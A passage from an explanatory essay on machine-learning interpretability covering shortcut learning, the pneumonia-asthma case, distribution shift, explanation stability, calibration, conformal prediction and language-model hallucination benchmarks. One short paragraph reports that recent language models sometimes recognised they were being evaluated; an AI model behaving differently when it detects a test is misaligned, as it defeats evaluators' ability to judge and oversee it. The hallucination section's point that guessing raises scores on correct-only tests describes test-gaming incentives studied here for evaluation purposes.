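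Explanations are one of several sources of certificates in this scheme. Suppose an attribution shows that an image classifier relies on spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. The useful conclusion is a prediction that the classifier will mislabel pictures of spoons without sauce. Someone can test this by photographing spoons on their own.

This is a convincing account of what finally counts as evidence, but the conditions "at will" and "relevant cases" are hard to meet. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and they choose them according to what they already suspect. The newsgroup classifier did well in testing because the test posts shared the quirk it relied on. Shen would reply that these were the wrong test cases for the contract. That is true, but it took an explanation to reveal it. Shen grants that interpretability can work with less data and can help when people cannot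 state precisely what they want from a system.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports occasional signs that recent language models recognised they were being evaluated. Shen's assumption that a model always gives the same output for the same input may still be correct. But if a model can tell test questions from real ones, the test questions are no longer a fair sample of the cases in the contract, and running more of them doesn't fix this.

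A more ordinary obstacle is lack of access to the model. The lender can run it as often as it likes, but a refused applicant has seen only one input and one output, and so has to trust either the letter or whoever tested the model. A regulator with permission to run the model can test the reason given in the letter. If the reason is a short time at the current address, the regulator can resubmit the same file with three years at the address instead of one and see whether the application is still refused.

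## Transferability: finding where a system will stop working

A regulator can learn how the loan model treats applicants today by resubmitting a refused application with the time at the address changed to three years. A lender that wants to use the model in another city, or keep using it after a recession, also needs to know whether it will still predict correctly who repays. Researchers call this transferability, but they use the word for three different things.

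Transferability most plainly means that the model works in the new setting. The lender can measure this by lending in the new city and seeing whether borrowers repay. Transferability can also mean that people see the model's limits in advance. A lender that knows its model misjudges students can decide their applications by hand, even though the model hasn't improved. People may also want to reuse what a model has learned, for instance by treating a pattern in a medical risk model as a clue about the disease. An explanation cannot by itself make a model work in a new city, but it may help people see the model's limits and reuse what it has learned.

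### Why a random split hides shortcuts

Developers usually shuffle their cases, fit the model to most of them and test it on the rest. The test cases come from the same place and period as the training cases, so the test only measures whether the model works on similar cases. Lipton contrasts this with the way people apply skills in unfamiliar situations.

Suppose the lender's past borrowers lived in a town where a factory hired many newcomers and then closed. People who had recently moved to their address often defaulted because they had lost their jobs. Years at address is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. In a city where most newcomers have just started well-paid jobs, the shortcut would make the model overestimate their risk of default. But shuffling puts former factory workers into the training and test data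 in about the same proportion, so using the shortcut improves the model's test score.

Relying on a shortcut can greatly inflate a test score. If the shortcut agrees with the outcome in 98% of cases, a model that uses nothing else scores 98%. But the borrowers fall into four groups: settled people who repaid, settled people who defaulted, newcomers who repaid and newcomers who defaulted. The model is right about everyone in two of these groups and wrong about everyone in the other two, so its average accuracy across the groups is 50%, the same as random guessing.

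Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, got almost exactly this result with image classifiers. One was trained to tell dark squares from bright ones in data where the background's brightness matched the right answer 98% of the time. It scored 97.5% on held-out images with the same pattern and 51.1% on a test set with four equal groups. Another was trained to detect breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, whose equipment gave the images different colour casts. Its accuracy fell from 99.0% to 55.3%. The testers could balance the groups only because they already knew what the shortcut was.

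### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, researchers studied whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum model. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on patients.

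A third, less accurate system that learned readable rules revealed the reason. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true of the data because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia dangerous and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

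The pattern would have been harmful in triage, where the hospital decides whom to admit. The model estimated patients' risk of death under the care they had received, but the hospital needed to know their risk if it sent them home. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% die without it. A model trained on the old records predicts a risk of about 5%, so the hospital sends these patients home without the care that had kept their risk low, and 25% of them die. A held-out test could not have revealed this problem, because the patients in the test data had also received intensive care. A corrected model would, if anything, perform slightly worse on that test. Hospitals could in principle collect better data by assigning treatment at random, but Caruana and colleagues note that this is usually unethical.

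The rule-based system had learned the asthma pattern, so the neural networks surely had too. The researchers could have fixed this problem, for example by retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned to send them home. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that anyone could find and change.

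Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a model that was both accurate and readable:

$$g(\text{expected risk}) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here g converts the risk to a scale on which contributions can be added, and β₀ is a constant. Each f_j is a curve that gives the contribution of one feature, and each f_ij does the same for a pair of features. A person can therefore inspect the whole model as a set of 56 graphs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a standard black-box method.

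The asthma graph showed a lower risk, as expected. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. A doctor can delete such a graph or redraw it. Another graph showed a lower risk for patients without a blood urea result, presumably because doctors hadn't ordered the test for people who looked well. That pattern wouldn't hold in any hospital that tests everyone.

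AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk about the case, states that the 1990s network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. Nobody noticed, because the rule-based system had no rule about it. This is a serious problem when a readable model is studied as a stand-in for a black box, because it can reveal only the patterns it has learned itself. The inspection also depended on readers who knew that asthma is dangerous, and they could have missed a shortcut that looked medically sensible.

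On its own, the graph fits two claims equally well: the false one that asthma protects against pneumonia, and the probably true and useful one that intensive care saves asthma patients. People can therefore easily reuse the wrong lesson. Whether the model is good also depends on its use. Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under normal care, but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

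### Searching for shortcuts in a black box

When no one can read the model, researchers look for shortcuts in four steps.

**Explain many outputs.** For images, the explanation is often a saliency map, or heatmap. One common method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the model's output and passes it backwards through the network. Each artificial neuron j divides its relevance R_j among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions z_ij:

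$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the output.

A single heatmap may look reasonable because that image doesn't contain the shortcut. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups heatmaps from many images by similarity. Ideally, each group corresponds to a different way the model reaches its answers.

Someone looks at a cluster and works out what its images share, because the classifier may be relying on that feature. In a well-known example, researchers found that a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs.

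To test whether a model uses a suspected feature, the tester adds or removes it, leaves everything else alone and checks whether the output changes. With the loan model, the tester would change the years at address in many files and score them again. A large change in the scores proves that the model uses the feature. To find out whether the feature is a shortcut, the lender still needs repayment records from another town or a good understanding of why newcomers defaulted.

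### How well the search and the repairs work

Delzer and Bender tested the search under difficult conditions on five image tasks: the squares, smiling faces, blond hair, the cancer images and the maturity of ovarian follicles. They made two versions of every task except the follicles, each with a different pattern of imbalance, which gave nine datasets in total. Each constructed dataset had 800 images for training and 200 for validation, and the rarest combinations of label and shortcut had only eight for training and two for validation.

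SpRAy found the shortcut almost perfectly when the shortcut was background brightness. It did much worse when the shortcut was a watermark that was bolder on most of the photographs of smiling faces. In one version, only a fifth of the 30 unsmiling faces it put in the bold-watermark group belonged there. It produced no usable groups for the blond-hair task, where the shortcut was the person's sex. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew most of the groups by hand on a two-dimensional map of the heatmaps. They knew what to look for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same groups.

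Some of these failures were informative. On the cancer images, SpRAy picked out a black bar that covered part of a few pictures and appeared in only one class. The bar may well have been a second shortcut that nobody had planted or suspected, but the study had no labels for it, so this could not be checked.

The study also compared five ways to correct a classifier that relies on a shortcut. DFR retrains the last layer of the network on a small dataset with groups of equal size, and Group DRO retrains the whole network with extra weight on the groups where it does worst. The other three use explanation techniques. P-ClArC finds the direction inside the network that represents the shortcut and removes it, while RR-ClArC trains the network to be less sensitive to that direction. CFKD generates counterfactual images that change the classifier's answer, and a teacher judges whether the true answer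 changed too. If only the shortcut changed, CFKD adds the image to the training data with its original label.

This table gives the average accuracy across the four groups for six of the nine datasets, rounded to whole percentages. The researchers supplied the correct group labels to every method except CFKD, which doesn't need them.

| Dataset | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
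|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, version 1 | 51 | 52 | 61 | 79 | 80 | 95 |
| Smiling, version 1 | 51 | 58 | 56 | 66 | 69 | 80 |
| Blond hair, version 1 | 73 | 73 | 73 | 74 | 75 | 79 |
| Cancer, version 1 | 55 | 63 | 73 | 72 | 81 | 79 |
| Cancer, version 2 | 75 | 82 | 81 | 82 | 75 | 75 |
| Follicles | 73 | 83 | 79 | 77 | 80 | 84 |

CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets, but it did not help on the second version of the cancer data, and the researchers couldn't work out why. Part of its lead comes from the study's design. The teacher, meant to stand in for a human expert, was a second network trained on balanced data, which a hospital with this problem lacks. DFR normally uses images the network has not seen, but here it had to reuse the training images. Bender is also one of the inventors of CFKD.

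The results are more convincing as evidence that wrong labels can undermine a repair. When SpRAy's group labels replaced the correct ones, RR-ClArC's score on the smiling faces fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. A better repaired version existed, but the researchers had to choose between versions by their scores on the validation images. These included only two images from each rare group, and SpRAy had mislabelled some of those. A developer can easily pick a bad repair this way and believe the problem is solved.

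### Medical shortcuts in multimodal models

Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, searched for shortcuts in models that take both text and images. Instead of grouping heatmaps and then naming the groups, they started from a list of names: the 20,000 most common English words, plus terms from dermatology. A separate model scored how well each word fitted each image. From these scores, they found a direction v_k in the multimodal model's internal activity for each word k. They then measured how much a small step in that direction would change the model's support S for the answer "malignant", averaged over N images:

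$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\langle \nabla_{a_i} S(a_i),\, v_k \big\rangle$$

Here a_i is the model's internal activity for image i. A positive score means that the concept pushes the model towards "malignant".

The first test of the method used artificial images and a model, OpenFlamingo-4B, trained to rely on chosen features. The scores matched the measured effects well for six of the eight pairs of features, but failed for the two pairs that concerned position (left or right, top or bottom), which ordinary heatmaps handle well. A harder test used a feature that counted against the answer in training but tended to appear with it in the audit images. The method got the direction of the feature's effect right 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a simpler method that only looked for correlations between features and outputs. This matters to a hospital that audits a model with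 its own images, because a correlation there may reflect the hospital's habits rather than the model's behavior.

When OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct assessed photographs of skin, the concepts that raised its predicted chance of cancer included "tattoo" and "purpura" (purple spots caused by bleeding). The images that best matched these words showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark a spot for biopsy, so the model had apparently learned to detect a doctor's suspicion. Janizek and colleagues then drew ink dots on generated images of plain skin. The dots affected the prediction on dark skin whether or not the prompt included worked examples, but on light skin only when it didn't. A model's use of a shortcut can therefore depend on the prompt, and an audit with one prompt is weak evidence of how the model will behave with another.

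OpenFlamingo-4B gave lower cancer probabilities when the background was a face or a scalp, and tests with generated images confirmed this. On chest X-rays, a concept labelled "wiring" corresponded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Labels such as "tattoo" are only rough guides, so a person has to look at the images and design the follow-up test. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on commercial models that people can only query. The evidence comes from small open models and doesn't show which shortcuts the leading systems use.

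### Shortcuts that the explanation cannot show

A heatmap marks parts of the image given to the model, so it can't show that the model failed because its usual shortcut was missing. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) demonstrated this by adding a red square to the corner of the sheep images used for training, but not to the test images. The classifier learned to rely on the square and often mistook sheep without one for cows. Grad-CAM, a standard heatmap method, mostly highlighted the sheep. Anyone who saw that map would think the model had relied on the sheep and misclassified it anyway.

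Their solution is to look at the training data as well. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers in whatever direction reduces its error on an example. If a training image and the test image call for similar adjustments, the method counts the training image as influential:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}},\ \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big)$$

L is the model's error on each image, and θ is the model's internal numbers. The method then finds the pixels of the training image that most affect S. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the map highlighted the square.

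Bacha and George also varied the share of dog training images that carried a patch, from none to all. As the share rose, the classifier increasingly mistook ships with the patch for dogs, and more of the highlighted pixels fell inside the patch. The method therefore tracks how strongly the model relies on the shortcut. But the patch was conspicuous and the researchers had put it there, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone who suspected nothing would find a subtler shortcut.

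In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help users detect shortcuts they don't already suspect. They trained models to rely on planted shortcuts and tried three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, measures of a model's sensitivity to human concepts, and rankings of the most influential training examples. None was effective when the user didn't know what to look for, especially if the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also pointed to shortcuts that the model did not use.

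*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests, more hopefully, that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It evaluates an explanation method by comparing its explanations for models with and without a shortcut. A consistent difference would mean that the explanations contain information about the shortcut. Developers need more than this, because those with only one model have no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

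The 2026 work improves on this in places. A list of 20,000 words can bring up a feature that nobody thought to test, but only if the words can describe it. The experiment with ink dots guards against false alarms. Clustering can reveal unexpected features such as the black bar, but SpRAy was reliable only for the simplest shortcut. In practice, as Adebayo and colleagues found, explanations that reveal no shortcuts still seem to be weak evidence that a model doesn't use them.

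### Estimating the damage after a shift

Once a model is in use, the lender can ask whether new applicants differ from the old ones and how much worse the model will perform as a result. It has the new applicants' forms straight away, but it will not know for years who repays.

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026), a paper from J.P. Morgan, describes a method of the same name (EPA) for this situation. EPA estimates a model's error on new cases by giving more weight to the old cases that resemble them. Suppose the loan model is wrong about 5% of settled applicants and 20% of newcomers. Newcomers were a fifth of applicants in the old town, so the overall error was 8%. If they are half the applicants in the new city, the reweighted estimate is 12.5%.

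With many features, countless sets of weights would match the new data. EPA picks the most even one, so that a handful of unusual cases cannot dominate the estimate. The weight of old case i is

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\exp\langle \xi, \Phi(X_i)\rangle}{\sum_j \exp\langle \xi, \Phi(X_j)\rangle}$$

Φ describes a case by sorting each of its features, and the model's prediction, into one of ten ranges. The method chooses ξ so that the weighted old cases fall into each range as often as the new ones do.

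EPA repeats this matching on different subsets of features to explain the shift. It reports the smallest subset that makes the old data resemble the new data about as well as any other subset does. In the loan example, it would ideally report that years at address had changed.

Amoukou and colleagues tested EPA on real differences between US states and years in census data, and on artificial shifts, including 292 made by splitting income, credit and health data on one feature at a time. For census shifts that raised the model's error by 24 to 34 percentage points, EPA's estimates were off by 5.5 points on average, compared with 16 to 19 for the other methods. EPA detected 98% of the harmful census shifts. On the 292 artificial shifts, it detected only 77%, slightly fewer than one other method, but with far fewer false alarms.

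The evidence for the explanations is narrower. In one group of artificial shifts that changed both the features and the share of positive outcomes, EPA identified the responsible feature 86% of the time, and the best competing method did so 83% of the time. The researchers had created these shifts by splitting the data on a single feature, the kind of change EPA assumes. They could not score explanations for the census data because nobody knows the right ones.

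EPA depends on several assumptions:

- **Some single model could do well in both settings.** If newcomers default in the old town and repay in the new city, and nothing else on the form distinguishes the two groups, no such model exists. Amoukou and colleagues accept that no reweighting method can then be expected to work.
- **The ranges capture the differences that matter.** EPA matches features one at a time, so it can miss a change in how they combine, such as more newcomers who also have large debts.
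- **For explanations, only a few features have shifted.** Given those features and the outcome, everything else must follow the same pattern as before.
- **The features have a clear meaning.** Amoukou and colleagues designed and tested the method for tables of data, not for images.

Using the pneumonia model for hospital triage would have violated the first assumption in a way that EPA could not detect. Asthma patients would have gone home without the care that had kept them alive, but the patients arriving at the hospital would have had the same ages, test results and histories of asthma as before. There would have been nothing for EPA to reweight, so it would have predicted no loss of accuracy.

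Retraining on outcomes from the new setting also improved the model more than reweighting old data did. For census shifts that raised error by 14 to 24 points, retraining on cases from the new setting with known outcomes improved the model by 27.4%, compared with 13.9% for retraining on old data with EPA's weights and 12.9% for retraining on the same old data without weights. A lender entering a new city could therefore start with a small number of loans and wait for the first repayments before relying on the model there.

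## Confidence: stable explanations and truthful uncertainty

Before the first repayments arrive from the new city, the lender's staff have to decide how much to rely on the model's scores and explanations. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call this goal confidence, but they define it as a generalisation of robustness and stability, which is too loose to measure. A developer can split it into three parts and test each one. Similar applicants should get similar explanations. Different explanation methods should give the same reasons for the same decision, unless someone can say why they differ. The model's predicted probabilities should match how often the predicted outcomes occur.

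### Whether similar applicants get similar reasons

Suppose the lender refuses two people whose files are almost identical. If one letter names debt as the reason and the other names the time at the address, both applicants may fairly wonder whether the reasons mean anything. The usual measure of this problem is the local Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

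$$L(x) = \max_{\|x-x'\| \le \varepsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for applicant x, x′ is a slightly different applicant, and ε sets how different x′ may be. A low value means the explanation is stable. Testers can't try every nearby input, so they try many and report the largest ratio they find, which may be lower than the true maximum.

For the original loan formula, LIME returns the weights 2, −3 and 1 for every applicant, so L is 0. The Shapley values change from one applicant to the next, by up to 3 points for each unit of debt, so L is 3. The lower L does not make LIME the better method, because its weights and the Shapley values describe different things. A method that named debt in every letter, whatever the model did, would also have an L of 0. Stability is therefore useful only in an explanation that has already passed some test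 of faithfulness.

An explanation can also be unstable because the model is, as with the version of the loan model that deducts 3 points from anyone who owes at least a year's income and has been at their address for less than two years. The refused applicant owes exactly a year's income, so the deduction applies. Compared with the average applicant, the Shapley values are −1 for income, −3 for debt and −3.5 for years at address. Someone who owes 2% less avoids the deduction, and their values are −1, −1.44 and −2. The inputs differ by only 0.02, so L is at least 108.

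But the score has also jumped, from 1 to 4.06. A smoother explanation would hide that jump, and the applicant would not learn that paying off 600 of the 30,000 they owe would gain them 3 points. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues hold that unstable models should not produce interpretations that people trust. This advice suits a scientist using a model to learn about the world, since a pattern that disappears after a slight change in the data is probably not real. But it would work against a lender looking for faults, who would find the jump through an accurate explanation of the unstable model.

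Testers should therefore record the change in the score next to the change in the explanation. If the explanation changes sharply while the score stays the same, the explanation method is the more likely cause, though not the only possible one. For example, a lender might rate debt and address separately and use the lower rating as the score. An applicant rated 4.0 for debt and 4.1 for address scores 4.0 because of debt. If the two ratings are swapped, the score is still 4.0 but is now set by the address, so a faithful explanation has to change.

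### Noise and bias in the explanation method

Some explanations change even when the applicant and the model are the same. LIME makes its altered copies at random, so a second run uses different copies and fits slightly different weights. Shapley estimates for models with many features have the same problem, because the software samples the possible orders of adding features instead of working through all of them.

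In the refused applicant's case, the exact calculation splits the 3-point deduction evenly between debt and address, which puts address (−3.5) narrowly ahead of debt (−3) as the main reason. If the software samples only ten orders, there is a 38% chance that debt comes after address in six or more of them, which gives debt enough of the deduction to become the main reason. With a hundred orders, the chance of debt becoming the main reason falls to about 4%. A model with three features has only six orders, so in practice nobody would need to sample.

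Developers often deal with this by fixing the random seed, the number that determines which samples the software draws. Every run then gives the same answer, so a simple repeat test detects no instability, but the answer is just as likely to be wrong as before. Drawing more samples reduces the error, and running the method several times with different seeds shows how large it is. If debt and address swap places between runs, the letter should name both.

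Taking more samples cannot fix an error that always goes in the same direction. LIME and many ways of computing SHAP values replace features with placeholders, so they create the same strange inputs as removal tests of faithfulness. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe an image classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, it answered "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Masking pushed its answers towards "healthy" in general, so an attribution computed from them would wrongly count irrelevant patches as evidence of the tumour.

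Their remedy leaves the model alone and adjusts its outputs. If z is the list of raw scores that the model gives to the possible answers, the corrected scores are

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants, six numbers in total when there are two possible answers. Sridhar and colleagues chose them so that the corrected answer on a masked input would match the model's original answer on the full input as closely as possible. They tested this on eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables. On the brain scans, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were better at preserving the model's answer on their own with the correction than without it. The bias depends on how much of the input is missing, and a separate correction for each level of masking worked better than a single one.

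The correction takes little computation, and it works on models that people can only query, as long as those models return their scores. But it is meant to produce the same answer with and without the masked features, and sometimes the answer should change because those features mattered. Applying six numbers to the output probably can't hide much of that change, since the numbers don't depend on which patches are missing. However, the explanation describes the corrected model, not the original one that the hospital is using.

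### When explanation methods disagree

Developers who run two explanation methods on the same decision often get two different answers. Krishna and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They compared six post-hoc methods across eight models and four real datasets, and the methods often disagreed, whatever the type of model or data. Of the practitioners they interviewed, 84% said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. The practitioners seemed to have no principled way to resolve them.

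Explanation methods still disagree about the same prediction. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) applied four methods to a neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. A method based on gradients, which measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each feature, gave most weight to a family history score. SHAP gave most weight to blood glucose. Body mass index counted against diabetes in SHAP's explanation, but LIME and integrated gradients showed it counting in favour. A doctor asking whether the patient's weight had contributed to the result could have got either answer, depending on the method.

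LIME and Shapley values can disagree even when both are exactly right, as they do for the original loan formula. LIME gives debt the largest weight (−3), while address has the largest Shapley value for the refused applicant (−2), and two of the three signs differ. They differ because LIME's weights give the effect of one more unit of each feature, while the Shapley values give the points this applicant lost on each feature compared with the average applicant.

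Shapley values also depend on the reference applicant, so two people can use the same method and still disagree. Suppose approved applicants of the same age have an average income of 4, a debt of 0.2 and two years at their address, for a score of 9.4. Measured against them, the refused applicant's Shapley values are:

- income: 2 × (3 − 4) = −2
- debt: −3 × (1 − 0.2) = −2.4
- years at address: 1 × (1 − 2) = −1

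The main reason changes from years at address to debt. The two explanations disagree more by some measures than by others. The table shows the results for four of the measures that Rawal and colleagues describe.

| Measure | What it counts | Result for the two explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features that appear in both top-two lists | 1 of 2 |
| Rank agreement | Features in the same position in both top-two lists | 0 of 2 |
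| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order | 1 of 3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the full rankings, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | −0.5 |

If the lists held three features, feature agreement would be perfect, because the model has only three. An agreement score therefore means little without the measure used and the length of the lists.

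This disagreement is easy to resolve because one explanation compares the applicant with all applicants, and the other with successful applicants of the same age. The lender has to choose a comparison and state it in the letter, though being free to choose also lets it pick the reason it would rather give. The diabetes case is harder. Rawal and colleagues trace such differences to the model's outputs on invented inputs that are close to the patient's but may not resemble any real patient. Each method probes those inputs differently, so the methods can differ even when the model's outputs are sensible for every real patient.

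Researchers have tried to settle disagreements with a further test, but this only helps if they accept that test's idea of faithfulness. Rawal and colleagues propose one such test, AXE, which uses no invented inputs. If an explanation names debt and years at address, AXE finds the past applicants closest to this one on those two features, ignores their incomes, and checks whether the model gave most of them the same decision. An explanation scores well if the features it names are enough to predict the model's output. However, a feature can predict the output even if the model doesn't use it. If people with large debts have nearly always just moved, and the model uses only debt, an explanation that names debt would score little higher than one that names years at address.

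*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead changes the model. Developers train a neural network not just for accuracy, as is usual, but also so that explanation methods agree about it, and they can choose how much disagreement to allow. This could be an improvement if it makes the model simpler and easier to describe. But agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is right. LIME and SHAP can both remove features by replacing their values with the same placeholder, and if that placeholder pushes the model towards predicting "healthy", both methods will make the same mistake.

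Sometimes explanations differ because the models differ. Rawal and colleagues call a group of models that make similar predictions a Rashomon set. Suppose the lender retrains on last year's records, in which people with large debts had nearly always just moved. One training run might produce a model that penalises debt and another a model that penalises recent moves, and the two would make almost identical decisions on those records. Their explanations should differ, because the models will treat a long-settled applicant with a large debt in opposite ways. A developer who insisted on one correct explanation for both would miss this. The agreement measures also miss smaller differences between models. In one of the paper's examples, two models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and of 0.5 and 0.3 get the same scores for the same explanation, because the order and signs of the weights are the same.

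### Probabilities that match what happens

So far, confidence has been about reasons. The lender also wants to know how likely each applicant is to repay. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the outcomes, so that of all the borrowers to whom it gives an 80% chance of repaying, 80% repay:

$$P(\text{repays} \mid \text{stated probability} = p) = p$$

To check this, the lender sorts past loans into groups by stated probability and compares each group with its repayment record. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

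$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{stated}_b - \text{observed}_b\big|$$

Here n_b is the number of loans in group b, and N is the total. With 1,000 past loans, the figures might look like this:

| Stated chance of repayment | Loans | Repaid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 470 (94%) | 1 point |
| 80% | 300 | 210 (70%) | 10 points |
| 60% | 200 | 90 (45%) | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 6.5 percentage points. This single figure does not show that the model is accurate about safe borrowers but greatly overestimates the chance that risky ones will repay. The lender can correct this by reporting 70% instead of 80% and 45% instead of 60%, which leaves the loan formula and the order of the applicants unchanged.

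A model can have a low ECE and still be uninformative. Of the 1,000 borrowers, 770 repaid, so a model that gave everyone a 77% chance would have an ECE of zero but wouldn't help a lender choose between them. Errors can also cancel out within a group. If the 300 borrowers in the middle row were half settled people, of whom 90% repaid, and half newcomers, of whom 50% did, the corrected figure of 70% would match the group's average but be 20 points too low for the settled people and 20 points too high for the newcomers. Lenders also see repayments only from people they approved, so they have no record of whether the model's probabilities are right for the applicants they turned away.

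### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction takes a different approach to uncertainty. Instead of a probability, it gives a set of possible outcomes, along with a guarantee of how often the set will contain the true one. It works with any model, including a badly calibrated one, and needs only some past cases that played no part in training. With 99 past loans and a target of 90%, the steps are:

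1. For each loan, take the probability that the model gave to what actually happened and subtract it from 1. The result is large when the outcome surprised the model.
2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. In general, with n cases and a permitted error rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Suppose the value there is 0.6.
3. For a new applicant, keep every outcome that would surprise the model by no more than 0.6, meaning every outcome to which it gives a probability of at least 40%.

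An applicant with an 85% chance of repaying gets the set "repay". One with a 30% chance gets "default". One with a 55% chance gets both, which tells the loan officer that the model cannot decide at this level of reliability. The guarantee is

$$P\big(\text{true outcome} \in \text{set}\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

If the new applicant comes from the same source as the 99 earlier borrowers, their result is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking of all 100, so there is at least a 90% chance that it falls among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces more sets that contain both outcomes.

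But the guarantee is an average over applicants. The sets might contain the true outcome for 98% of settled people and only 58% of newcomers, and if newcomers are a fifth of applicants, the overall rate is still 90%. The guarantee also requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that any order of old and new cases is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If newcomers make up half the applicants in the new city, the same sets, still labeled "90%", contain the true outcome only 78% of the time. Reweighting the past loans, as EPA does, can restore the guarantee, as long as similar people repay at the same rate in both places.

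### How often language models guess

A language model can avoid some errors by admitting that it does not know. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models do this. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Another language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The firm then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

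$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate estimates how often a model guesses when it does not have the answer. A model that attempted every question and never gave a partial answer would score 100%, even if it answered most of them correctly.

The rate varies widely among leading models. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The rate also varies with reasoning effort. Carbon's 11% was at high effort, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists it at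 4% at medium effort.

These rates do not measure how many wrong answers a user will see, because a model that answers more questions correctly has fewer left to guess at. The firm also publishes the share of correct answers and a net score, which is the share correct minus the share incorrect. Subtracting the net score from the share correct therefore gives the share of incorrect answers.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate |
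|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 guesses slightly more readily than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers because it knows more. The guessing rate can rise without any new mistakes. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. It guessed wrong on 10 of the 50 questions it didn't get right, a rate of 20%. If its successor learns the answers to 20 of the declined questions, the rate rises to 33% with the same 10 errors. From Argon to Carbon, however, the share of all questions answered wrongly rose along with the rate.

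Which model is better depends on what a wrong answer costs. Fable 5.2 gives 21 more correct answers per hundred questions than Carbon and about 7 more incorrect ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good. The same reasoning tells a model when to answer. If a wrong answer costs c times what a right one is worth, answering pays only when the chance p of being right satisfies

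$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Under the net score, where c is 1, a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If c is 3, it should answer only when it is at least 75% sure. When a test counts only correct answers, c is 0 and guessing always improves the expected score.

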